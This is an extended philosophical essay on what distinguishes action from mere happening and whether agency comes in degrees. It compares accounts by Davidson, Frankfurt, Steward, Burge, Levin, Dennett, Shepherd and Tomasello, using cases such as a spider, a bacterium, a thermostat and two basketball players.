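The table uses Davidson's test for intention and the more demanding reading of "reason", which requires a reason to show some point in what the agent does.

| Case | Does someone do it intentionally, under some description? | Does someone do it for a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil narrows | No | No |
| The bacterium swims towards sugar | No | No, though the swimming has a function |
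| The spider walks | No, if intentions require language; otherwise open | No, unless serving the spider's purpose is enough |
| The reader moves her tongue | No, since she is unaware of it | No |
| The driver changes gear | Yes, as part of driving home | Yes, and she could give it if someone asked |
| The supporter jumps for joy | Yes | No |
| The graduate takes a job | Yes | Yes |

Neither test requires deliberation, so the driver who changes gear without thinking about it passes both. The tests give clearly different answers only for the jump for joy, where the intention test fits ordinary judgment better, since hardly anyone would say that the supporter's jump merely happened to her. Whether the spider passes either test depends on how much one takes having an intention or a reason to require, and given the difficulties with Davidson's step to language, there is no agreed way to settle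 that.

The tongue is the most awkward entry in the table because both tests group it with the pupil, and neither accounts for the reader's ability to stop moving it.

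## The view that acting requires only control by the whole creature

The reader can stop moving her tongue as soon as she notices it, and Harry Frankfurt made control of roughly this kind the mark of action. In "The Problem of Action" (1978) he objected that causal theories define action only by what came before a movement, such as the beliefs and desires that caused it. A movement could have the right causes and still be out of the person's control once it had begun. For Frankfurt, a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is going on.

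One of Davidson's own examples supports the view that acting requires control. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack, and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the movement and would have been reasons for it, but he lost his grip rather than letting go. Di Nucci (2013) argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that such cases trouble people because people take control to be necessary for acting. Causal theorists often reply that an intention must also guide and sustain the movement. That reply brings control into their theory and implies that a movement's origin is not enough to make it an action.

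### Guidance as readiness to correct

Frankfurt began with purposive movement, which is a broader class than action. A movement is purposive if some mechanism is ready to correct it when other forces would push it off course, and if whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the correction. The second condition seems to exclude a stream that flows round a boulder, since the pressure of water against rock explains both the obstruction and the detour. A thermostat appears to meet it, because a separate device turns up the heating when a draught cools the room.

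The movement of a pupil is purposive too, since it keeps the amount of light entering the eye within bounds. But Frankfurt did not equate the person with the mechanism that guides it. He distinguished movements that the agent guides, which are actions, from movements that something in the agent guides.

An agent can guide a movement without doing anything to it. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene and "in a position to do so more or less effectively". Di Nucci explains that control has to be passive in this way because, if controlling a movement were itself an action, defining action by control would be circular.

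Readiness and effectiveness both come in degrees. The driver may be alert or drowsy, and his brakes may be good or nearly worn out. A car is clearly under the driver's guidance when he is alert and clearly not when he is asleep, but Frankfurt did not say at what point between them guidance stops.

The ability to intervene may also be too weak a requirement for action. A person can hold her breath whenever she likes, yet for most of the day her breathing carries on much as her digestion does. Malte Hendrickx's *Agentially controlled action* (2023) criticises "mere capacity views", on which someone who can intervene in a movement is performing a controlled action whether or not she intervenes. He points to cases in which bodily subsystems, rather than the agent, generate the control. A driving instructor with a second set of pedals could take over at any moment, but while the learner drives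 well, the learner is the one driving. The coasting car is a more persuasive example than breathing because nobody and nothing else is steering it.

A defender of Frankfurt can answer that he required more than an ability to step in, since any corrections the movement needed would have to come from the person. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open what it takes for a correction to come from the person and not from some system inside her.

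### Frankfurt's spider

A spider acts when it walks across its web, but not when someone picks it up and moves it the same distance. Frankfurt held that the same contrast holds between a woman raising her arm and someone else lifting it for her. In each pair, only the first case is purposive behaviour that belongs to the creature as an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, the walking spider controls its legs directly, and their movements have a purpose for the spider.

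The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* Lecture 11 reconstruct his argument against intention in steps:

- There is a contrast between actions and mere happenings in the lives of spiders.
- The contrast in human lives is the same.
- Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
- So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore it cannot explain the contrast in people.

The claim that spiders have no intentions is open to doubt. Another set of notes, *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, mentions *Portia*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. The notes also quote the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks that spiders very likely lack intentions made up of concepts but that animals can control their behavior flexibly without them. Someone who counts such control as a simple kind of intention can keep intention as the mark of action.

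*Mind and Reality* suggests that the claim of sameness is a better target. The contrast between winning and losing is the same in chess and in a foot race, yet checkmate explains it in chess and crossing the finishing line explains it in the race. In the same way, intention might explain the contrast between acting and undergoing in people, while something simpler explains it in spiders. This objection only weakens Frankfurt's conclusion, because one can still ask what makes checkmate and crossing the line both cases of winning, and what makes the woman and the spider both agents. If spiders have no intentions, the answer about agents can't mention intention. So Frankfurt's argument still counts against intention as the threshold of agency, but it allows that people usually guide their movements by forming intentions.

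### Idle movements as tryings

Frankfurt's account probably counts the reader's tongue movement as an action, though it is unclear whether anyone can be prepared to intervene in a movement she does not know about. O'Shaughnessy held that all bodily action involves a trying, or an exercise of the will, that brings about a movement which could also have occurred without any action. If a dentist pushes the reader's tongue aside, it moves without her trying to do anything. When it strays along her teeth, she is moving it herself, so O'Shaughnessy counted such sub-intentional movements as acts. His account seems to draw a sharp line between actions and other events, since an event either involves a trying or does not.

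Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, takes up his idea and points out that it covers much of everyday life. People shuffle, jiggle and twiddle things all day, sometimes rhythmically and with some control, and wander up and down rooms for no particular reason. A theorist who thinks action requires suitable beliefs and desires must either credit people with unconscious ones in all these cases or deny that much everyday activity is action. Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, likewise thought that the question of what action is applies to spiders, to people's unconscious peripheral movements, and to anything else that is not involuntary.

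The weakness in O'Shaughnessy's account is the notion of trying. Buehler complains in *Guidance of Visual Attention* that no defender of such an account has said what a trying is. The word suggests conscious effort, and the reader whose tongue moves makes none. If "trying" means only whatever makes a movement the agent's own doing, it names the difference between the tongue and the pupil without explaining it. This is a good objection to trying as an explanation, but it does not show that the difference is unreal. The tongue remains a strong example of something a person does without intending it.

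### Steward's four conditions

Helen Steward's own account is mainly about animals. In *Animal Agency* (2009) she argues, partly from studies of infants, that people have a concept of an agent that is simpler than the concepts of belief and intention. If a cockerel suddenly crosses a farmyard, an onlooker might say that it saw a dog through the gate, wanted shade, or was trying to get nearer the hens. None of these explanations attributes a belief to the cockerel. Steward can therefore concede to Davidson that animals may have no beliefs in the full sense and still maintain that they act.

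On her account, an agent meets four conditions:

- It can move the whole, or at least some parts, of something that people are inclined to think of as its body.
- It is a centre of some form of subjectivity, so that it has a point of view on its surroundings.
- It has at least some rudimentary states of mind, such as trying, wanting or perceiving.
- It settles certain matters about the movements of its own body.

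The last condition is the most distinctive. Instinct may require the cockerel to look for food, but Steward thinks that the cockerel settles where to look and which way to go, and that nothing fixed those details before it acted. Her view therefore implies that nothing acts if determinism is true, where determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens later. She accepts this consequence and defends it in her 2012 paper under the name Agency Incompatibilism.

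That is a strong commitment for a theory of animal action, because whether any animal acts would then depend on the laws of physics. Much of the appeal of settling doesn't depend on the stronger claim. A cockerel might choose its route by its own perceptions and wants even if earlier events had caused them. But without the stronger claim, settling is hard to tell apart from Frankfurt's guidance.

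Steward uses the paramecium to show that people can be wrong about what is an agent. This single-celled creature swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, and under a microscope it may look as though it is trying to get somewhere. She argues that once we learn that a few simple equations govern its movement, there is only the body and the forces acting on it, and nothing left for a paramecium-self to control. The same reasoning seems to threaten the agency of worms, cows and people, whose movements also depend on chemistry. Nagel described the general worry when he wrote that doing seems to vanish from a world of neural impulses and muscle movements.

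Steward replies that a lower-level explanation need not replace a higher-level one, and that action dominates behaviour more and more as organisms become more complex. But someone could say the same about the paramecium, since equations that describe its path need not replace the description of it as looking for food. The difference between the paramecium and the cockerel would then have to lie in how simple the equations are and how much of the behaviour they cover, and both vary by degree.

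She does not claim the line is sharp. In a note, she remarks that red differs from pink even if there is no fact about how to classify some shades between them.

### Burge and the paramecium

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge counts the paramecium as an agent. He calls the simplest kind of agency "primitive agency", and his examples include eating, swimming, mating, navigating and parenting. According to Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Burge thinks these are all functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, which comes from its central behavioural capacities and not purely from its subsystems. Burge did not offer this as a definition, and he expected his examples to guide the account.

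Burge distinguished actions from two other kinds of process. Muscle spasms, the small jumps of the eyes and simple reflexes belong to parts of an animal, so he did not count them as the animal's behaviour. Shivering, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights are behaviour of the whole animal, but he counted them as passive because the animal's central capacities do not produce them. He drew a similar distinction for the paramecium. Proteins passing through its membrane are only a process in the cell, but when it turns the opening of its gullet towards food, the whole paramecium is doing something.

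The view depends on what counts as "central". Burge said that in larger animals the central processes are roughly those that the central nervous system controls, and he thought we could begin to draw a similar distinction for a paramecium. Pollon objects that this test fails even for larger animals. The hypothalamus, deep in the brain, starts and stops shivering, and areas of the brainstem control coughing and sneezing, so the test counts all three as active, though Burge called them passive.

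A paramecium has no nervous system, and the closest thing it has to a control centre is the nucleus. But the nucleus regulates nearly every process in a cell, so control by the nucleus does not distinguish actions from other processes. The nucleus also does not steer the cell from moment to moment. In single-celled swimmers like the paramecium, sensors and gates in the cell membrane let in charged particles, which change how the hairs beat. In a paramecium, a flexible inner skeleton also helps the cell change direction. But the membrane and skeleton do not direct reproduction, which Pollon takes to be the single-celled counterpart of mating. So no one part of the cell controls everything on Burge's list and nothing else.

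Burge could answer that "central" refers to the function of coordinating an organism's parts, not to a location. Pollon replies that cells also coordinate their digestion and their daily rhythms. One might then add that an action must deal with something outside the organism, as turning towards food does and digestion doesn't. But the deer's freezing meets both conditions. Pollon concludes that the account is trivial, since Burge's commitment to his examples makes it compatible with any biological finding. That seems harsh, because Burge presented the account as a rough characterisation. But the argument then depends on his examples, and the paramecium is one of those in dispute.

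### Bacteria as agents

Barandiaran and colleagues, who count bacteria as minimal agents, set the line at about the same level in "Defining Agency" (2009), but they start from how living things maintain themselves. Their definition has three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings as a unit, through its own activity.
- Asymmetry: the system is itself a source of activity in its surroundings and is not merely pushed about by them.
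- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by some norm, so that the activity can go well or badly for it.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs the membrane that encloses it, powers its own swimming, and adjusts its swimming in ways that help keep it alive. A pollen grain drifting in the same drop of water fails the asymmetry condition. The conditions do not require a point of view, so Steward's doubt about the paramecium does not arise. They are less helpful in the human cases, because they identify agents rather than actions. The reader meets them, but they do not distinguish moving her tongue from digesting her lunch.

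Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that bacteria are agents but not cognitive agents. He defines agency as the capacity to respond, in one's overall behaviour, to affordances, which are the opportunities that surroundings offer to an organism. If agency required cognition, he argues, people would have to treat bacteria either as mere automata or as thinkers. He rejects both options because bacteria adapt too well to count as mere machines but lack thinkers' open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. On his view, agency increases along a continuum from single cells to the most sophisticated thinkers.

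Fulda's view therefore sets a lower limit on agency than Steward would and allows degrees above it. It is not clear how firm this limit is, because writers usually explain an affordance as a possibility for action, and a critic may ask how anyone can recognise an affordance without already knowing what counts as acting.

### The seven cases under the lower tests

The table applies Frankfurt's guidance, O'Shaughnessy's trying, Steward's four conditions, Burge's central capacities and the three conditions of minimal agency. A dash means that the test classifies the person but doesn't settle whether the movement is an action.

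| Case | Guidance | Trying | Four conditions | Central capacities | Minimal agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pupil narrows | No | No | No | No | – |
| The bacterium swims towards sugar | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| The spider walks | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The reader moves her tongue | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unclear | – |
| The driver changes gear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
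| The supporter jumps for joy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| The graduate takes a job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

The supporter's jump is a problem for the reasons test but not for these tests, because none of them depends on what the jump was for. They also treat the tongue better than Davidson's test did, and only Burge's leaves it in real doubt. The central nervous system moves the tongue, but it also produces shivering, and Burge's account doesn't make clear which of his examples the tongue resembles more.

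Most of the disagreement is over the bacterium. The verdicts of "probably" and "probably not" are based on Burge's and Steward's conclusions about the paramecium, a larger and more complicated cell. Burge and Steward could agree about how a paramecium swims. Both hold that an action must belong to the whole creature, but Steward also requires a subject to own it. More observation of paramecia would not resolve this disagreement unless the two sides first agreed on what such a subject must do.

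Steward is also cautious about small animals with nervous systems. A moth that repeatedly flies into a light seems to her to show a fixed response, and she raises the possibility that worms and insects, like the paramecium, might not count as agents. The spider passes her test only if its walking isn't a fixed response.

### The creature and its parts

Every test in the table that excludes the pupil does so because the person does not move it. *Mind and Reality* notes that guidance alone would be too broad for this purpose. The structure of a web guides a spider's steps, as a road guides a driver. Frankfurt therefore needs guidance that is attributable to the agent, but he did not explain what makes guidance attributable to an agent.

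Buehler says any theory of agency must explain this. In his example, a person reaches for an apple, and her motor system computes how far to bend each finger and turn the wrist. The motor system therefore has goals of a sort, but they are not her goals. A theory that defined action as movement caused by a representation of a goal would have to say which representations belong to her and which belong only to her motor system.

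Buehler's proposal for primates relies on the central executive system, which coordinates information from the senses and other psychological subsystems. It allows an animal to switch between tasks, hold relevant information in memory and suppress distractions. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries uses this system to move its attention from place to place. If a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its view, a different system shifts its attention, and the macaque is passive in that shift. Buehler conjectures that every agent has some central structure, not necessarily a psychological one, that unifies its capacities when it guides what it does.

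This gives the phrase "by the whole creature" a definite meaning in at least some cases, and it rests on experiments. But it has trouble with the case of the reader moving her tongue. Her executive system is occupied with the newspaper and, as far as anyone can tell, is not directing her tongue. Someone could say that the tongue is still under its control because it could stop the movement. But then an unused ability to intervene is again all that makes the movement an action, and breathing would count as an action too.

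Pollon instead suggests utopic behaviour, which does not need a central part. This is movement towards the best overall place for an organism, given needs that may conflict. He attributes it to single-celled algae and small crustaceans as well as people. A response that balances several needs plausibly belongs to the organism that has them, not to one of its parts. But Pollon limits his account to changes of place, so it doesn't cover a woman who sits still and runs her tongue along her teeth, or a driver's hand on the gear lever.

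Each of these proposals describes something that comes in degrees. A woman's breathing, for example, is automatic while she sleeps. When she is nervous before a speech, she may slow it a little, half aware of doing so, and when she sings, she shapes every breath to the phrase. The same muscles work in each case, but the rest of her, including her plans and attention, has more influence over them in some cases than in others. A concertgoer who holds back a cough until the music stops has similar partial control, since he chose when to cough but did not choose to cough in the first place.

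If any contribution from the whole creature is enough for action, Pollon's evidence about the nervous system suggests that shivering and ordinary breathing are actions. If a larger contribution is necessary, a defender of the threshold has to explain why that amount matters, and Kirby's argument raises this difficulty for any threshold above zero.

The defender might look for an ability that a creature either has or lacks. Weighing one need against another is a reasonable candidate, because a creature that cannot do this seems to have only a collection of separate responses. But creatures can differ greatly in how many needs they weigh and how flexibly they do it. If Pollon is right about algae, the ability also appears very early, so it would put the threshold well below the one Steward wanted.

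Steward could accept gradual cases like these, since she allows that a real distinction can have unclear cases in the middle. But red and pink are a risky comparison for her, because pink is pale red, and adding white paint turns one into the other. If a paramecium and a cockerel differ in that way, they have different amounts of the same thing, and the word "agent" applies to one part of that scale.

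## The view that agency rises along a single scale

On the single-scale view, a paramecium, a cockerel and a graduate all have the same kind of agency, in different amounts. Its supporters, many of them biologists, usually begin with the fact that evolution and growth proceed by small steps.

### The continuity argument

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, gives a full version of this argument. As Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, sees it, taking evolution seriously means giving up the search for a bright line between real minds and "just physics". Applied to agency, the reasoning goes like this:

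1. Offspring differ only slightly from their parents, and a growing embryo differs only slightly from one moment to the next.
2. No difference that slight turns something with no agency at all into something with agency.
3. Chains of such differences link the graduate to the single cell she grew from and to the earliest living cells.
4. The graduate is an agent.
5. So everything in these chains has some agency, and its members differ only in degree.

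Levin also argues from engineering that there is no percentage at which a mixture of human and robot would start or stop being an agent. Biologists can already couple living cells to robotic parts so that the two work as one being, and he holds that they can do this in any proportion. He imagines a person whose brain drives an assistive device, making the whole 95 per cent human and 5 per cent robot, and, at the other extreme, a robot that carries a few cultured human brain cells.

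The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is the same kind of step that generates the sorites paradox. The premise also works in the other direction. A molecule in the early ocean was presumably not an agent. If no slight difference turns a non-agent into an agent, and slight differences link the molecule to the graduate, then she is not an agent either. To avoid this conclusion, a gradualist has to say that the molecule had a trace of agency or give up the premise.

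The first premise also does not support the second, because a small change in a structure can greatly change what depends on it. Suppose a group of nerve cells passes a signal round in a loop. If the signal keeps 99 per cent of its strength each round, less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after a thousand rounds, but if it keeps all of its strength, it never fades. This 1 per cent difference could determine whether a creature keeps hunting for prey that has moved out of sight or forgets it.

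DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, make a similar point about birds. Flight evolved gradually, but they think it explains nothing to say that birds' wingless dinosaur ancestors could already fly a little. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball defends talk of agency in biology against them, but he accepts a parallel case. Some organisms are multicellular only for a time, he notes, but it would not help to call the earliest cells multicellular organisms in groups of one. Both examples fit Steward's point about red and pink, that a line can be real even if it is blurred.

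One gradualist reply, from Levin, is that nobody has proposed a convincing line between agents and non-agents. People cannot agree whether fish, single cells or mitochondria really care about anything, and he takes this as a sign that the question is badly framed. The disagreement is weak evidence against a threshold, since people could fail to find a line that exists. But it gives defenders of a threshold some reason to say what changes there.

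A better answer is that an apparent threshold is often a steep but continuous increase. In the loop of nerve cells, a signal that keeps 99 per cent of its strength each round still has at least a third of it after about a hundred rounds. At 99.9 per cent, it lasts about a thousand. The creature's memory lengthens gradually as the connections improve, so the forgetful creature already had some memory, only much less than the other. Similarly, an animal that can slow its fall with feathered arms has some control over its movement through the air, though it cannot fly.

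This answer depends on finding a broader quantity, such as control in the air, that both sides of the supposed break share. For agency, the gradualist has to say what that quantity is, since the continuity argument would be compatible with several candidates.

### Four candidates for the quantity

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, using a chess computer as an example. On the physical stance, one works out the computer's next move from its circuits and the laws of physics. On the design stance, one assumes it will do what its designers built it to do. On the intentional stance, one treats it as wanting to win and knowing the rules, and expects it to move as a sensible player would. Against a good chess program, only the intentional stance is practical for most people.

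In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them predicts its behavior reliably and well. He did not propose units, but his idea suggests ranking things by how much one gains by explaining them through beliefs and goals. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is in the best place gains nothing, because everyone already knew it would stay there. A thermostat might have a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but treating it this way gains very little over knowing what it is for. Dennett imagined giving the thermostat more ways to find out about the room and to respond, and he saw no single point at which it would change from a simple device into something that really represents its surroundings.

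Levin's scale, which he calls an axis of persuadability, is closely related to Dennett's but concerns changing what a system does. To change the behaviour of a mechanical clock, someone has to alter its parts. They can change a thermostat's behaviour by adjusting the set temperature, without knowing how the heating works. A trainer can teach an animal with rewards without knowing how its brain stores the lesson. A person may change her plans because of an argument. People also respond to rewards and to surgery, so a system's place on the axis depends on the most efficient method that works on it.

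Levin gives the example of a pigeon that must learn to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. A trainer can teach it with food, whereas an engineer controlling individual nerve cells would probably not finish in a lifetime. He applies the same test at the bottom of the scale, where supposing that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold does not explain it any better.

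*Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, an overview of research on artificial life, says the idea implies that more persuadable systems have more agency. On that reading, a stubborn man whom no argument persuades would have less agency than his gullible neighbour, but he is no less of an agent. Levin could reply that the ability to follow an argument is what counts, and the stubborn man has it even when he rejects the conclusion. That seems right, but then the scale measures understanding, and persuasion is only one way of detecting it.

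In *Agency as Internal Control*, the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea look for the quantity inside the system. They start from goal-directed behaviour, which they identify by a thing's tendency to return to its path when knocked off it and to find that path from different starting points. They hold that something larger than the thing always guides such behaviour. A dung beetle, for example, uses the polarised light of the sky to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, where rivals might steal it. When experimenters put shields over the beetles' heads, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

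Babcock and McShea define agency as guidance in which the guiding thing and the guided thing are both within the same individual. When a current carries a swimmer out to sea, the current sets her direction. When another swimmer moves away from the shore to escape noisy children, the noise plays a part, but her own wish for quiet directs the parts of her brain that control her muscles. An individual has more agency when it has more nested levels of such guidance and more such systems running side by side. A rock falling down a well has almost none, a bacterium has some, a beetle has more, and a human has far more. A hurricane also has some, because its rotating winds direct the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

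On Babcock and McShea's scale, a bacterium has more agency when it tumbles aimlessly in still water with no trace of food than when it climbs towards sugar, since nothing outside it is influencing its direction. They say the same of a beetle with its eyes covered. They accept this strange consequence, comparing it to life without laws, and add that organisms do best by giving up some of their agency to their surroundings. So on their view agency is not the same as competence.

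These measures give different results for the covered beetle. By Babcock and McShea's measure, its agency goes up when it loses sight of the sky. By Dennett's, its agency probably goes down, because assuming that the beetle is trying to get away from the pile no longer predicts where it will go. By Levin's, its agency perhaps stays the same, since covering the beetle's eyes does not obviously change whether it can learn from rewards. The three measures therefore track different quantities rather than the same quantity in different units.

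Babcock and McShea also count the systems that regulate an animal's internal chemistry toward its agency. But digestion is a standard example of something that merely happens in a person. If digestion makes someone more of an agent, their scale ranks whole beings by how much they regulate themselves and does not settle which of their movements are actions. They give no rule for weighing one deep system against many shallow ones, and they describe the link between complexity and agency as a rough guide.

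Levin himself says that the degree of a system's cognition is not a single number but shorthand for the size and shape of its abilities. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) list eight conditions for an organism to be a cause in its own right, including activity that starts from within, and treat each as varying by degree. So one can think agency is entirely a matter of degree without thinking it rises along a single scale.

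### Control over a hundred trials

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd proposes control, the candidate that is easiest to measure. In *The Shape of Agency* (2021), he argues that someone has control over her behaviour when it repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans across suitable circumstances. A lucky shot shows little control, because the player could not repeat it. A shot she can make only from one spot shows some, and one she can make while running, tired or under pressure shows more.

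Suppose that two basketball players, Ana and Bea, each take 100 shots and plan every time to put the ball through the hoop. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Circumstances | Shots each | Ana scores | Bea scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, standing still | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| With a defender in front | 30 | 9 | 18 |
| Straight after a sprint | 30 | 12 | 15 |
| All shots | 100 | 57 | 61 |

Over these trials Bea has slightly more control. Now suppose that each player takes 80 shots alone, 10 against a defender and 10 after a sprint, and scores at the same rate as before in each condition. Ana would score 72, 3 and 4, a total of 79, and Bea would score 56, 6 and 5, a total of 67. Ana would now be well ahead, although neither player has changed.

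If the shots they don't take alone are split equally between defenders and sprints, the players are tied when half of all shots are taken alone. Ana leads above that share, and Bea leads below it. The ranking would stay the same for every mixture only if one of them scored at a higher rate in every row.

Shepherd says that the circumstances need careful specification. He also mentions basketball lore that a player who wants to make 40 per cent of her long shots in games should make 80 per cent in practice. That player would have two success rates, and which one counts depends on what the measurement is for. One might count only games, since she practises for them, but a coach hiring someone to demonstrate shooting technique could reasonably choose otherwise.

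Choosing the circumstances is harder when the things being compared live differently. A graduate would fail at catching flies in a web, just as a spider would fail at nearly everything the graduate does. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, meet a similar difficulty when they ask which biological systems could have goals. They imagine moving a system elsewhere in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. A free-living cell passes this test, and a gene on its own fails. But some stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome pass only if enzymes made by other such stretches are present. Bourrat and Barron conclude that the answer depends on the environment chosen, and that there is no general way to choose one.

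Shepherd's measure also depends on the plan. If Bea planned only to hit the backboard, she might succeed 98 times in 100, and nobody would say that this made her a more accomplished agent than Ana. A good thermostat, meanwhile, keeps a room at the right temperature almost every day of the year.

Shepherd's account can exclude the thermostat, though he grants that engineers rightly speak of control in systems that are not agents. For an agent to exercise control, he requires a mental state that sets out what is to be done and helps to bring it about. The mental state must also belong to the agent as a whole and not to one of its subsystems. He defines intentional action as the exercise of a sufficient degree of control in carrying out a good plan. Control can therefore vary smoothly among agents, but a system must meet the conditions for agentive control before its degree of control is relevant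 to its agency, so his view does not supply a scale that runs from thermostats to people.

### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

The psychologist Michael Tomasello also puts animals in an ascending order, but he thinks that they differ in how they organise their behaviour, and that there are only a few such kinds of organisation. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) he describes four, using living species as models of extinct ones:

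- Goal-directed agents, such as lizards, compare what they perceive with a goal and decide whether to act. A lizard can hold back from an insect until the moment is right.
- Intentional agents, such as squirrels, can also imagine several possible actions and their results and choose between them before moving.
- Rational agents, such as chimpanzees, can also reflect on their own decisions, and they understand something of what causes events and why others act.
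- Socially normative agents, who are human beings, form goals together and hold each other to shared standards.

Tomasello places creatures such as tiny worms below the lizards. They move and feed, but in his view they don't direct their behaviour towards goals. He explains the later steps by the problems animals faced. Early mammals, for example, lived in groups and competed for food, which favoured those that could plan. An intentional agent in his sense has a new level of control that supervises the older one.

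Tomasello describes agency as increasing in distinct steps rather than continuously. One squirrel may plan better than another, but a lizard that becomes very good at waiting does not come any closer to imagining alternatives. Tomasello accepts that one creature can have more agency than another, but he holds that they can also differ in kind.

A gradualist will say that the new level must have evolved gradually, so some ancestor of the squirrel had a very weak version of it. Tomasello can accept that, because a weak supervisor still does a different job from the processes it supervises. The evidence for where the steps fall is the weaker part of his account. A living lizard has had as long to evolve as a squirrel has, so it may be a poor guide to their common ancestor. Researchers have also tested mammals for planning much more often than reptiles, and a gap between the two might shrink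 with more tests of reptiles.

### Thermostats

Critics complain that a single scale includes things that plainly do not act. Dennett attributes a few beliefs to the thermostat, Levin ranks it above the clock, and Babcock and McShea include hurricanes.

One response is to accept that such systems are agents. If agency comes in degrees, as wetness does, a thermostat is an agent to a very slight degree, and nobody has to treat it like a person. Levin points out that crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams places it too high on his scale, because that description doesn't help anyone predict or control it. According to *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, an article on living things as machines, overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both mistakes make people less effective at dealing with the system.

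But this response changes the purpose of the word "agency". People began by using it to distinguish what someone does from what happens to her. If anything that regulates itself a little has some agency, a person has a great deal of it both when she kicks deliberately and when her leg spasms, so something other than her place on the scale has to distinguish the two.

A gradualist can instead require a system to meet some condition before placing it on the scale. Bourrat and Barron's test could serve as that condition, although they apply it only to living things. A thermostat would fail the test because it does not repair or copy itself in any environment. The scale would then start with self-maintaining systems, roughly where Barandiaran and colleagues put their threshold. This is a sensible position, but anyone who adopts it accepts a threshold at the bottom of the scale and needs a reason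 for it.

### Whose prediction counts?

On Dennett's measure, a thing's agency depends on how much someone gains by treating it as having goals, so it varies with what that person knows. An engineer who could calculate every move of a chess program would gain nothing by supposing that it wants to win. Dennett considered the case of Martians who could predict human beings from physics alone. It seems absurd that people would stop being agents because someone could predict them this way.

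He replied that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose a woman answers the telephone, learns her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to buy some wine on the way. Anybody who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian could reach the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and it would not see why countless other arrangements of particles, such as a different route home or a different car, would have led to the same result. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

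Levin takes a similar view. He calls estimates of agency observer-dependent, but he insists that experiments determine which way of treating a system lets us predict and control it most efficiently. The estimate can change with new experiments.

These replies show that there are facts about agency on this view, but how much agency something has still depends on the observer. The most efficient method depends on the tools available. If someone invented an easy way to steer pigeons through their nerve cells, the advantage of training would shrink, though the pigeons would be the same. A gradualist could fix a standard observer, but that choice would be as open to dispute as the choice of Ana's and Bea's circumstances. The objection does not affect Babcock and McShea, because the levels inside a beetle do not depend on who is studying it.

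### Is biological agency an empty idea?

In the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne criticize the claim that all organisms, including those without nervous systems, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that this idea yields no testable predictions, and they call it a concept without a research program.

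One of their reasons is that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. Animals reliably end up dead, whatever their starting point and whatever disturbs them along the way, but nobody thinks death is their goal. Biologists can avoid the problem by saying that a trait is for whatever it was selected for, but then the explanation is natural selection. DiFrisco and Gawne make the same complaint about wound healing. Saying that a wound heals because the organism pursues the goal of healing does not help predict when healing will fail, whereas an account of the signals between cells might.

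DiFrisco thinks the trouble comes from borrowing a psychological idea. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a concept for talking about human behaviour, and that extending it to all life risks attributing hidden self-awareness to living things.

Ball replies that his critics have mistaken a phenomenon for a theory. Biologists don't ask what photosynthesis explains beyond light absorption and electron transfer, because photosynthesis is the process they are trying to explain. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular fox will give up the chase or which way the hare will turn. Predicting that requires knowing how an animal combines information about its hunger, its fatigue and the terrain, and Ball would like a theory of agency to say how animals in general do this. His reply counters the claim that there is nothing left to study,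 but it doesn't show that foxes and bacteria have enough in common for one theory to cover both.

Others answer the demand for predictions directly. Gardner (2019), an evolutionary biologist, argues that thinking of organisms as agents with goals helps researchers build models and derive testable predictions, partly because people solve many logical problems more easily when the problems are about agents. Levin gives the example of gene networks, which biologists usually assume they can change only by altering the parts. Someone who wonders whether a network sits further up the scale will try training it with repeated stimuli, and computer models of such networks do show several kinds of learning. If cells behave like the models, doctors might time doses of a drug so that the cells do not get used to it.

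This is the best answer to the charge of emptiness, because it leads to an experiment that people might not otherwise have tried. Still, the experiment tests whether a network learns, and a sceptic could run it without using the word "agency". Bourrat and Barron think that talk of goals is a useful shorthand and a good source of hypotheses, even for a heart, which fails their test, but that it can also mislead. Biologists once assumed that worker bees exist to serve the queen, and so overlooked how much the workers control her.

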